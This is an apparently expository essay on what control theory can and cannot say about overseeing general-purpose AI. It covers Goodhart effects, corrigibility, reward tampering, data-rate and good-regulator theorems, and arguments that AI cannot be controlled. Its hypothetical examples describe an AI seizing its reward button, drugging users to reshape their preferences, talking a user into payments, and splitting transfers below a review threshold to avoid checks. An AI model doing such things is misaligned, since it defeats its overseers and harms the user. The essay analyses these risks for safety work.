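- **Causal:** The measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
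- **Extremal:** Strong optimisation reaches unusual conditions in which the old correlation no longer holds.
- **Adversarial:** Another agent manipulates the measure.

Control theory is good at estimation, and better estimation can often fix the regressional kind. Suppose an option's true quality is usually within about 2 of zero, and each reading is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An option of quality −1 may read 9 while one of quality 2 reads −8, so a controller that takes the readings at face value picks the worse option. A controller that knows the error pattern can infer that the option reading 9 has quality −1, because a quality of 19 is almost impossible, so it picks the better one.

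For the extremal kind, Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilisation, which limits how hard a controller optimises. The controller chooses at random from the fraction of a trusted set of actions that scores highest on its measure. If the measure is wrong by at most 0.01 on average across the set, it overestimates a choice from the top tenth by at most 0.1 on average, and one from the top hundredth by at most 1. The weak point is the trusted set, since there is no general method for finding one or for estimating the measure's average error across it.

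### Inputs with authority over behaviour

An input has authority only if it can bring the system to the target, so the target has to lie in the reachable set. For a language model, nobody can calculate this set from the equations, and it may depend on how the conversation began. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that if even one opening is adversarial, there may be no target that is reachable from every opening. They therefore require only that a user can reach the target from most openings, such as 90% of them. Even this range of targets can be narrow, as in one test they describe, where five turns of feedback gave control over barely half the range of formality in the writing of Gemma3-4B, a small language model.

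The controlled system may also have reasons to resist. Demski and Garrabrant list corrigibility as an open problem: how to get an AI to allow changes to itself, or even help with them, when its goals give it an incentive not to.

The practical answer is to use inputs that work without the AI's cooperation. Nadia can ask her assistant not to send money to strangers, or she can have her bank permit transfers only between her two accounts. The bank's limit holds whatever the assistant computes, but its authority stops at the bank, so an assistant could get round it by talking Nadia into making a payment herself. Some researchers argue that no input could keep its authority over a far more capable AI.

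### A reference that comes from outside

A controller acts to reduce the error r − y, the gap between the target and the output. If r is outside the loop, the controller can do this only by changing y, but if r is inside, it can also change r. When Nadia's target is £300 and the output is £260, persuading her that £260 is enough removes the error just as well as finding another £40.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss several attempts to fix this problem. If programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like, AIXI can get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what they want. Moving the button into a guarded box inside the agent does not help, because an agent that seeks high output from the box still has an incentive to break in. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a design that predicts the outcome of each plan and has the present box score it. Plans to tamper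 with the box then score badly, because tampering has no value by the present box's criteria.

The difficulty then lies with the people whose wishes the box represents. An agent whose task was to satisfy people might give them a drug that made them want nothing but the drug, because that would make its job easier. Preferences that an AI can change are therefore a problem even if the AI has no interest in its own reward signal.

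Moving references are routine in engineering. An autopilot, for example, accepts new headings. Chin and colleagues, who expect people to keep resetting their goals, arrange those goals in levels, from ideals through strategy and tactics to daily operations. In control terms, each level can supply the reference for the one below, so the arrangement handles changes that come from a higher level. Control theory has many methods for following a moving reference, but none for deciding whether the reference moved for a legitimate reason.

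### A controlled system that changes slowly enough

When a controller learns about a system while steering it, what it learned has to remain true long enough to be useful. The single-copy example shows this if its growth factor varies:

x(t+1) = a(t)x(t) + u(t)

An adaptive controller can calculate the previous growth factor from its last two measurements and its last input. It then tries to cancel the growth by applying u(t) = −a(t−1)x(t), so each step multiplies the deviation by a(t) − a(t−1). If a drifts from 1.2 to 1.3, the multiplier is 0.1 and the deviation almost disappears. If a alternates between 1.2 and 2.5, the multiplier has size 1.3 and the deviation grows without limit, even though the controller learns every value exactly. A fixed controller that applied −1.85x(t) would shrink the deviation, because its multiplier has size 0.65 for both values of a.

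A general-purpose AI can change at several speeds. The provider may replace the model between two of Nadia's messages. An agent may finish hundreds of actions before she reads about the first. An agent that edits its own instructions changes f as it runs. The controllers at Amo Alonso and Pavone's four levels can also work against one another, as with the holiday budget. Engineers manage this with cascaded control, in which the inner loops settle before the outer loop acts again. Amo Alonso and Pavone acknowledge that nobody has yet applied these tools to their framework.

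A person doesn't have to be faster than the AI at everything. In a cascade, the outer loop should be slower than the inner one, and it can work well if the inner loop settles reliably. Designers can also insert pauses. If the bank holds large transfers for a day, Nadia has a day to catch a mistake, although the transfers she wants are delayed too.

### A controlled system that does not anticipate the controller

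Economists met this problem when they tried to steer economies with optimal control theory. Kydland and Prescott (1977) concluded in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the theory suits systems in which outcomes depend only on the current state and present and past decisions. In an economy, people also respond to what they expect the government to do later.

Their example is a flood plain, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose building houses there gains the residents 5, an undefended flood would cost them 20, and a levee costs the government 12. Once the houses exist, the levee is worth building, because 12 is less than 20. The residents foresee this and build, and society loses 7. If the government could bind itself never to build the levee, the residents would face a loss of 15, nobody would build, and society would lose nothing. Without that commitment, society ends up worse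 off even though the government makes the best available decision at each moment.

Kydland and Prescott also give the exact condition for the usual method to work. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period, π₂ the policy in the second, and S the social value of everything that happens. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives treats x₁ as fixed. It therefore leaves out the term

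(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (the total effect of x₁ on S)

and its choice is optimal only if this term is zero. Either people's earlier behaviour did not depend on the later policy, or that behaviour made no difference to S.

An AI that can infer how its overseers work creates the same dependence. If Nadia reviews only transfers above £500, an assistant that has learned this can send £490 twice without review. The function f now depends on her checking rule, so a model estimated under that rule may be wrong once she changes it. Re-estimating the model after every change does not reliably fix this. When Kydland and Prescott tried this approach on economic models, it usually converged on a suboptimal policy. In some cases it did not converge, and efforts to stabilise the economy made the economy less stable.

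Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only partial predictability. The assistant's choices could depend on Nadia's checking rule even if it didn't know the £500 limit and had only noticed that she questions large transfers more often than small ones.

One defence against anticipation is for the controller to commit to a rule in advance, as a government does by outlawing houses on the flood plain. Another is to act at random, as Nadia would if she checked a random tenth of all transfers, whatever their size. Kydland and Prescott note that a controller facing nature never needs to randomise, whereas one facing other decision-makers sometimes does. Perrier suggests modelling interacting AI systems as a dynamic game and looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. To calculate one, an analyst needs to know what each side wants, which may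 be uncertain for an AI.

### What classical control can relax

Perrier answers critics who think AI is too complex for control theory by pointing to the branches of the theory that deal with uncertainty. They do weaken several of the premises, but each has a condition of its own:

- **Robust control** works for every system within a stated range. In the example with a varying growth factor, a gain of 1.85 works for any a that stays between 0.9 and 2.8, even if a changes at every step. Somebody has to know that range.
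- **Adaptive control** learns unknown numbers in an equation whose general form the engineers already know.
- **Stochastic control** estimates hidden states and allows for noise, given the probabilities involved.
- **Game-theoretic control** allows for an opponent, given the opponent's options and, in many versions, its objectives.

Aircraft designers can get such information from wind tunnels and test flights. AI developers can measure some of it for a fixed model on a fixed task, but a range that held in testing may not hold in a new kind of conversation.

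With those conditions met, classical control does not require exact knowledge of the state, noiseless measurements, unlimited inputs, or a system that is unchanging or passive. It still needs a boundary and an externally supplied objective, because all of these methods start by specifying a controller and what it should achieve. It also assumes that the measurements capture the right thing, which cannot be checked from the measurements alone. Dropping any of these assumptions requires a different framework, such as one in which the AI has to infer the person's goal.

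| Premise | Available relaxation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Treat small leaks as disturbances | An AI that can alter its controller or meets copies of itself |
| Usable state | Estimate and correct a few relevant quantities | Behaviour for which nobody has a sensor |
| Outputs that measure what matters | Filter out noise, optimise less strongly | A measure that is wrong or that the AI manipulates |
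| Inputs with authority | Plan within known limits, use restrictions outside the AI | Targets beyond reach, and persuasion |
| Outside reference | Follow changes that come from a slower loop | Changes that the AI itself caused |
| Slow enough system | Adaptive or robust control, compulsory pauses | Rapid changes of unknown size |
| No anticipation | Commitment, random checks, game theory | An opponent with unknown aims |

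## Theorems about what any successful controller needs

When a control-theoretic description fits, mathematicians can sometimes prove that any successful controller needs a certain resource. The main theorems of this kind concern how many distinct responses a controller needs, how fast information must reach it, and how much information it must have about the system it controls.

### Enough distinct responses

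Ashby derived the law of requisite variety from a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance determines the row of a table. The controller, which Ashby called a regulator, chooses a column based on that row, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

Suppose that each month Nadia gets a surprise bill of £0, £100, £200 or £300, all equally likely. Her assistant can either do nothing or move £100 from her savings into her current account. The cells show the net change in the current account.

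| Surprise bill | Do nothing | Move £100 |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 | +£100 |
| £100 | −£100 | £0 |
| £200 | −£200 | −£100 |
| £300 | −£300 | −£200 |

If the assistant moves £100 for the £100 and £300 bills and otherwise does nothing, only two outcomes occur, £0 and −£200. No rule leaves fewer, because the entries within each column are all different. A single response can therefore produce a given outcome for at most one bill, and two responses for at most two, so four bills lead to at least two outcomes. By the same argument, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes.

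Ashby also proved the law for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals log₂N for N equally likely possibilities. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and let H(R | D) be the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. Then

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R | D) − H(R)

The four bills carry 2 bits of uncertainty. Two responses carry at most 1 bit, and H(R | D) is zero because the assistant follows a fixed rule. At least 1 bit of uncertainty therefore remains in the outcome, which matches the uncertainty over whether it is £0 or −£200.

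The proof needs one condition: if the response is held fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(E | R) ≥ H(D | R). The joint uncertainty of D and R splits in two ways:

H(D) + H(R | D) = H(R) + H(D | R)

H(E | R) is at least as large as H(D | R). Replacing H(D | R) with H(E | R) turns the right-hand side into the joint uncertainty of R and E, which is at most H(R) + H(E). So H(D) + H(R | D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and rearranging gives the law.

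The condition fails when one response deals with many disturbances. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting another K bits from the bound. If Nadia keeps £300 spare and cares only whether the rent is covered, doing nothing works for all four bills. *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and gives the example of a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement. These two actions normally let it find food and avoid many kinds of poison.

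The law also concerns how many different outcomes occur, not how good or bad each one is. The rule that leaves two outcomes costs the current account £100 a month on average. If the assistant instead moved £100 whenever there was a bill, three outcomes would occur and their entropy would be 1.5 bits, but the average cost would fall to £75, which Nadia would probably prefer.

The version of Ashby's law of requisite variety most relevant to people overseeing AI treats the controller as a communication channel. Ashby concluded that a regulator cannot remove more variety than it can carry as a channel. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they carry 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of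 the 10 million that complete regulation would require.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a person supervising thousands of AI agents needs as many responses as the agents have actions only if each action needs its own response. Often one response covers many actions. A bank limit blocks countless different bad transfers, and a stop command ends any of them. Ashby stressed that the law is a theorem about arrangements in a table and does not depend on experiment. Observation has to establish which table describes the situation people actually face. Chin and colleagues list requisite variety among four things that anyone needs to be in control.

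A person can also get the variety they need by delegating. Ashby considered a person who chooses the target and a perfect regulator that must obey, which gives the person complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances. Nadia needs to send only 2 bits a month to choose among four savings targets, and the assistant can handle hundreds of transactions for her. But this arrangement assumes that the regulator obeys, and Ashby's law gives no reason to expect that of an AI.

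### Enough information per step

Ashby's game treats each disturbance separately. In an unstable system, old errors grow while new information arrives, so the controller needs information at a minimum rate. For the system

x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), with |a| > 1

the data-rate theorem requires more than log₂|a| bits of feedback per step on average. This is about 0.26 bits for a = 1.2, the growth factor of the single-copy example, and 2 bits for a = 4. Any higher rate is enough if the messages are well designed.

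The proof tracks the controller's uncertainty, measured as the length L of the interval known to contain x. One step stretches the interval to length |a|L, and the control input can shift the interval but not shorten it. A message of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ pieces of the interval, so it can cut the length by at most a factor of 2ᵇ. The uncertainty therefore shrinks only if |a|/2ᵇ < 1, which requires b > log₂|a|.

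A rate below one bit per step means the controller can wait between messages. With a = 1.2, three steps stretch the interval by a factor of 1.73, so one yes-or-no answer every three steps is enough to shrink it. Four steps stretch it by a factor of 2.07, so one answer every four steps is not enough.

Tatikonda and Mitter (2004), in *Control under communication constraints*, studied this problem for a channel between the sensor and the controller. They derived upper and lower bounds on the channel rate that different control objectives require, and in many cases the bounds coincide. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts that for a state with several components, the minimum rate is the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable eigenvalues λ. It also credits Nair and Evans with a version for systems with random noise, where stability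 means that the average squared deviation stays bounded.

A controller that only just meets the minimum can still perform poorly. Suppose a = 4 and a disturbance of size up to W hits the system at every step. With M possible messages per step, the controller can keep the deviation within W/(1 − 4/M). Eight messages (3 bits) keep it within 2W and five messages keep it within 5W, but with four messages (exactly 2 bits) the deviation can grow without limit.

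Gaps in the feedback can prevent stabilization even when the average data rate is high. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) derives conditions for channels whose rate changes over time. For example, suppose a = 4 again, and the controller has a 90% chance of getting a perfect reading at each step and otherwise gets nothing. Each missed reading multiplies the squared deviation by 16, so on average it grows by a factor of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 per step, even though the perfect readings carry unlimited information.

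Transmission errors cause a similar problem. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter consider channels that cannot carry log₂|a| bits per step without any errors. Such a channel can make errors for arbitrarily long periods, and uncertainty builds up that the controller cannot resolve.

The theorem's minimum rates are low, which is encouraging for human oversight, but the damage may become too large to correct long before the reviewer runs short of bits. If an agent takes 1,000 actions between reviews and its deviations grow by 1% per action, the reviewer needs about 14.4 bits per review, slightly more than a four-digit PIN carries. Between reviews, however, a deviation grows about 21,000-fold, and the theorem assumes that the reviewer can make a correction of any size.

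The theorem also assumes that the sender knows the state and sends the best possible messages. If an AI summarizes its own work, the sender is part of the controlled system, and even a long report may leave out the useful information. Nobody has measured a growth factor for a general-purpose AI and its users, and a single factor may not exist. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, one formula covers linear systems whether the controller must hold the state at a point, keep it inside a set or bring it back from anywhere, but for nonlinear systems these are different problems.

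### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant went further and argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a controller needs a model of what it controls. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people disagree about whether it proves the claim in its title.

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the outcome Z depends on the system's state S and the regulator's response R, and a good regulator makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. If a regulator sometimes answers the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state. Any randomness left in its responses doesn't affect the outcome, so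 the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". The assistant's rule for surprise bills qualifies because it assigns one transfer to each bill, even though it makes the same transfer for bills of £0 and £200 and can't be used to predict next month's bill. If one response were best for every bill, a rule that always gave that response would qualify too. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since an assistant that emptied Nadia's account every payday would make her balance perfectly predictable.

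John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state S, so it has nothing to reconstruct. In his first repair, the regulator sees only some data X and must maximise expected utility, the average value of the results. The best response depends on X only through the probabilities that X implies for S, so a regulator without unnecessary complications responds the same way to any two sets of data that imply the same probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also extends the theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge.

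The repaired regulator still only behaves *as if* it had calculated those probabilities. To show that something inside it must represent them, Wentworth splits the information into two rounds. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M and loses access to X. Later it receives Y, which determines the decision it faces, and it has to act on M and Y alone. He proves that M must correspond one-to-one with the probabilities of S given X, under four conditions:

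- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It has to store information from one round to the next.
- It stores as little as optimal decisions allow.
- Y can pose a rich enough set of problems. Whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, some Y makes the best response different.

Suppose next month's heating bill will be either normal or £100 higher, and the assistant can pass only a short note to its future self. If Nadia will only ask which is more likely, one bit is enough, because a 60% chance and a 90% chance of the higher bill give the same answer. If she might be offered insurance against the extra £100 at any price, the note has to distinguish the two chances, because insurance at £75 is worth buying at 90%, when the expected extra cost is £90, but not at 60%, when it is £60. To work for every price, the note must contain the probability itself, and storing as little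 as possible means leaving out everything else, such as the dates of old bills.

This setup resembles machine learning, with training data as X, the network's weights as M and a user's request as Y. The theorem does not strictly apply to a trained network, which is neither exactly optimal nor as compact as it could be. But it gives a reason to expect that training on many different tasks with limited storage favours models of the world over lists of stored answers.

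### The internal model principle

Control engineers have their own theorem about models, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published for linear systems in 1976. It explains why a controller that responds to the accumulated error can remove the effect of a constant disturbance. Add such a disturbance w to the single-copy example, and give the controller a memory v:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w

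u(t) = −1.1x(t) − v(t),  v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.2x(t)

The memory stops changing only when x is zero, and x can stay at zero only if v equals w. If w is 1 and the system starts with x and v at zero, then after ten steps x is 0.05 and v is 0.97. The controller has built up a copy of the disturbance and subtracts it. But a memory that holds a constant value cannot match a rising disturbance. If w rises by 1 at every step, the same controller settles with an error of 5. To remove that error, it needs a second memory that can reproduce a steady rise.

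Hepburn and Wonham later proved a more abstract version, which Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate in terms of sets of states. It has four assumptions:

- An environment produces the disturbances, and neither the controller nor the controlled system affects it.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays in them.
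- Once there, the controller runs without responding to further input.
- Once there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Under the third assumption, the controller moves from state to state by itself. Under the fourth, the environment's state determines the controller's state. The controller's state changes therefore have to correspond to the environment's, so the controller contains a simplified copy of the environment.

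For example, Nadia's water bill arrives every second month, starting in January. Once the account is on target, her assistant can alternate between paying the bill and setting money aside. These two states model a twelve-month calendar in the theorem's sense, because every odd-numbered month corresponds to "pay" and moving to the next month always corresponds to switching states. A controller with only one state would also satisfy the definition, so the theorem is substantial only when different disturbances require different corrections.

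Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption strong and hard to motivate. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself. They also point out that many control strategies violate the third assumption. For instance, a controller that has to keep correcting for noise never runs on its own. An assistant that deals with people has to make such corrections most of the time. The environment also cannot react to the controller, but Nadia spends differently after a reminder, so she would have to count as part of the controlled system.

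Baltieri and colleagues give a Bayesian interpretation in which each state of the controller is a belief. "Pay" stands for the belief that the month is odd-numbered (January, March and so on), with no probabilities attached. They prove that the changes in these beliefs are consistent with Bayesian filtering, the standard method for tracking a hidden state that changes over time. This case is unusually simple because the beliefs never overlap and observations never alter them. The model is also a relation that an outside analyst can draw between two systems, and no component of the controller has to contain it.

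Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take the same approach to simple artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. They show that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. This makes the claim far more general but less useful to somebody inspecting an AI, because success alone guarantees that such an interpretation exists.

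### World models in general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long goals needs a much more demanding kind of model, one that can predict what each action will lead to. For these agents, the proof refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not need such a model because an agent can keep looking at the world.

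They assume a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Given a goal and the history so far, the agent's policy picks an action. The regret condition requires that, for every such goal,

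probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × probability that the best possible agent succeeds

With δ = 0 the agent is optimal, and with δ = 0.9 it need only do a tenth as well as the best agent. The theorem is that anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, an optimal agent that handles goals of depth 51 yields an estimate of P that is accurate to within 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.9 yields the same accuracy at depth 501. An agent that handles long enough goals therefore yields accurate estimates even if it usually fails.

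In the proof, an analyst extracts the agent's model by offering it a series of bets. Suppose a reminder stops Nadia from making an impulse purchase with probability 0.3, and the analyst wants to recover this number from the assistant's choices. The goal covers ten such reminders, and the assistant must choose between two ways to succeed: at most r of the reminders work, or more than r do. The analyst offers the choice again with different values of r.

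| r | Chance that at most r work | Chance that more than r work | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than r |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

An optimal assistant switches at r = 3, so the analyst can infer that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. More reminders would narrow the range. An assistant with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet when the two are close, so it could switch anywhere from r = 2 to r = 4, which makes the estimate less precise.

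Richens and colleagues also prove that the long goals are essential. An agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. The result agrees with Wentworth's repair that an agent needs a model because of the breadth of what it may have to do, so a thermostat, which has one fixed task, doesn't need one.

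They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on different amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the regret condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and this error shrank at about the rate in the theorem as the agents managed longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in small environments.

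The result is attractive for oversight because the analyst needs only the agent's choices, not its weights. Richens and colleagues propose using recovered models to check an agent's plans in domains that people do not understand well enough to model themselves. Scale is a serious obstacle. If Nadia's finances had the 3,038 states of the earlier summary, with four actions in each, the analyst would have to recover about 37 million probabilities, each through its own series of bets.

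The theorem also bears on whether an AI can anticipate its overseers. If their behaviour is part of an environment that meets the assumptions, the policy of an agent that achieves long goals there encodes how they respond to its actions. The proof does not show that the agent uses this information to plan or has anything like knowledge of it. The theorem does not cover real overseers, because their habits change and no agent can observe their full state.

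The theorem also guarantees little about rare events, because an agent can meet the regret condition without having learned them. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.006 even for an optimal agent, six times the probability. The theorem excludes irreversible events by assuming that every state can be reached from every other. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while its recovered model was unreliable about the accidents that overseers most want to prevent.

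## Arguments that a general-purpose AI cannot be controlled

The theorems in the previous section set out what a controller needs. Some researchers argue for a stronger conclusion, that nobody could control a sufficiently capable AI by any method. How much such an argument establishes depends on how reliable the control has to be:

- **Perfect control** never fails, whatever happens.
- **Probabilistic control** keeps the chance of failure below a stated figure over a stated period.
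- **Temporary control** has to hold only for a limited time, for example until the AI has finished a particular piece of work.

A safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 99% chance of lasting ten years, about a 61% chance of lasting 500 years, and no chance of lasting forever. But if engineers keep improving it so that the yearly risk halves every century, it has about an 82% chance of never failing. An argument against perfect control may therefore not rule out probabilistic or temporary control.

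### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program, Halt, could do so. Somebody could then write another program, Q, that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. Q does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. Given its own text, Q would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so Halt cannot exist.

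Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to an AI far more intelligent than any person. Their argument has four premises:

1. Containing the AI requires a test that always finishes, blocks the AI whenever running it would harm people, and otherwise lets it run.
2. The AI can run any program on any input, and harming people is among the things it can do.
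3. A test that was right in all these cases would also solve the halting problem.
4. No program can solve the halting problem.

They conclude that no program can contain the AI. To establish premise 3, they take any program T and input i and construct a new program:

HaltHarm(T, i): run T on input i, then harm people

T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anybody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops. If Harm(R, D) is the test of whether program R harms people when given input D, then

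Harm(HaltHarm, (T, i)) = yes, if and only if T stops on input i

Anyone with a perfect test for harm could therefore find out whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

Suppose Nadia's assistant runs a script that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers, and sends her savings to a stranger if it finds one. Predicting whether the script will do harm requires settling the conjecture. But her bank can prevent the harm without that prediction, by letting the script run and refusing the payment. The theorem concerns predictions about a program's whole future, and a monitor can still block a harmful instruction that it recognises when it comes up. Monitoring helps less when a harmful plan consists of steps that each look innocent.

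Forecasts are also possible if the checker may reject harmless programs. The bank could approve only scripts that it can prove will move no more than £300 a month between Nadia's own accounts. But a checker that always gives an answer and never approves a harmful program must reject infinitely many harmless ones. If it rejected only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would make it a perfect test, which the theorem rules out. Premise 1 excludes any checker that rejects harmless programs by definition, because it requires every harmless program to be free to run.

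Designers can also choose which programs to build. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares the theorem with the result that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. People can still prove particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, and engineers have proved that particular operating systems correctly implement their specifications. In answer to premise 2, the response argues that people could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, even one that surpasses humans at every task humans routinely face.

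Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argued that formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligent AI would take the state of the world as its input, which they think it would need to help with epidemics or climate change. Premise 2 is also less far-fetched than CSER suggests, because AI agents already write and run programs that nobody chose in advance. However, an operator can ensure that all these programs stop by giving each one a time limit.

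A greater practical difficulty is that the proof treats "harm people" as a single labelled instruction. Whether an action does harm depends on its consequences, and nobody has a complete definition of harm that a checker could use. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that writes symbols on a tape, and a busy beaver is the machine with a given number of states that leaves the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. In 2021, the record for five states belonged to a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked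 proof that the record-holding machine is the five-state busy beaver. The general problem remains undecidable, but people solved the five-state case by studying individual machines.

The halting argument therefore rules out only perfect control. In a 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues described containment as impossible in principle, but in the published version they limit the claim to total containment. They add that, at best, people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A low average error rate would give little protection if the AI could search for the programs on which the checker fails. The theorem does not apply to temporary control. If the people containing a program know its inputs, they can find out what it does in its first million steps by simulating them.

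### Yampolskiy's four types of control

Roman Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does | What determines the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The passenger's literal words |
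| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Her words, within the limits of common sense |
| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, because she probably needs a restroom | The car's estimate of what she wants |
| Delegated | Takes her to the gym without waiting for an order | The car's judgement of what is good for her |

His argument runs as follows:

1. People can control an AI only in one of these ways or in a mixture of them.
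2. Explicit control is impossible, because there are orders that no AI can obey.
3. Under delegated control, the AI makes the decisions, so people are neither in control nor safe.
4. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and each gives up some safety and some control.

Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have complete safety and complete control together.

To support premise 2, he imagines giving the AI the order "Disobey!" The AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. He compares this with the sentence "This sentence is false" and with Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements are unprovable.

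The contradiction is real, but it lies in the order, because no action can fulfil "Disobey!" A person could not comply either. Yampolskiy himself describes a fixed tic-tac-toe program as fully controllable in every sense, yet that program would fail in the same way if it took spoken orders. Controllability requires only that the controller can reach every target in a stated range, and Chin and colleagues likewise define control in terms of attainable goals. A car with a stop button avoids the paradox because nobody can use the button to give that order.

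The highway example is more persuasive. If the car obeys the passenger's order to stop, she may die, and if it drives on, it overrules her. In Yampolskiy's words, "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." But this conflict arises only for harmful orders, so the car can still obey all the others. The passenger can also decide before the journey that "stop" should mean "stop at the first safe place". If the car then drives on until it can stop safely, it departs from her literal order but follows a rule she chose.

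For premise 3, Yampolskiy considers a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us. They might hold values that present people reject, and an AI that served them would be controlling us. This is a serious objection to an AI that imposes its forecast of our future values. He also claims that a superintelligent adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful. This is wrong. Satellite navigation is useful to a driver because it has better information about the roads, and the driver would gain nothing if it gave directions to a different destination.

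Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from many fields and argues that solving the control problem would mean several of them were wrong. He warns that he is "forced to cherry-pick quotes" because he can't reproduce whole papers. The results are mostly sound, but some are much more relevant to AI control than others.

He cites control theory's finding that some systems are uncontrollable or unobservable. Whether this is true of a given system depends on its equations, though, and many systems are both controllable and observable. He also argues that people cannot model a superintelligent AI, and he takes Ashby's work to show that they would need to model it to control it. But under Conant and Ashby's theorem, even a fixed rule counts as a model, so the theorem does not require overseers to understand the AI's reasoning. Touchette and Lloyd showed that each bit of information a controller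 gathers lets it reduce a system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information. This limits what a controller can achieve with a given amount of information, but a controller may not need to reach that limit.

Some of the other results show that people can want incompatible things, such as different kinds of fairness in predictions. Suppose that two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would default. An AI correctly flags 80% of the future defaulters in each group and wrongly flags 20% of everybody else. In group A, 40 of the 50 flags are right. In group B, only 16 of the 32 are right. The error rates are equal, but a flag is much stronger evidence of default in group A. When the groups' default rates differ, no imperfect predictor can have the same rates of both kinds of error in each group and also make a flag equally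 strong evidence of default. Human loan officers face the same limit, and both they and an AI can still meet a target whose requirements are compatible.

If humanity as a whole is supposed to control an AI, the different references that people would give it have to be combined. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule for combining individual rankings meets every reasonable condition. Parliaments also have this problem, but they still pass laws that officials carry out.

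A theorem by Foster and Young, which comes closer to the position of an AI's overseers, shows that in some strategic situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict one another from observed actions alone. Overseers can also examine an AI's internal activations or restrict what it can do, but the theorem is a good reason not to rely on its past behaviour.

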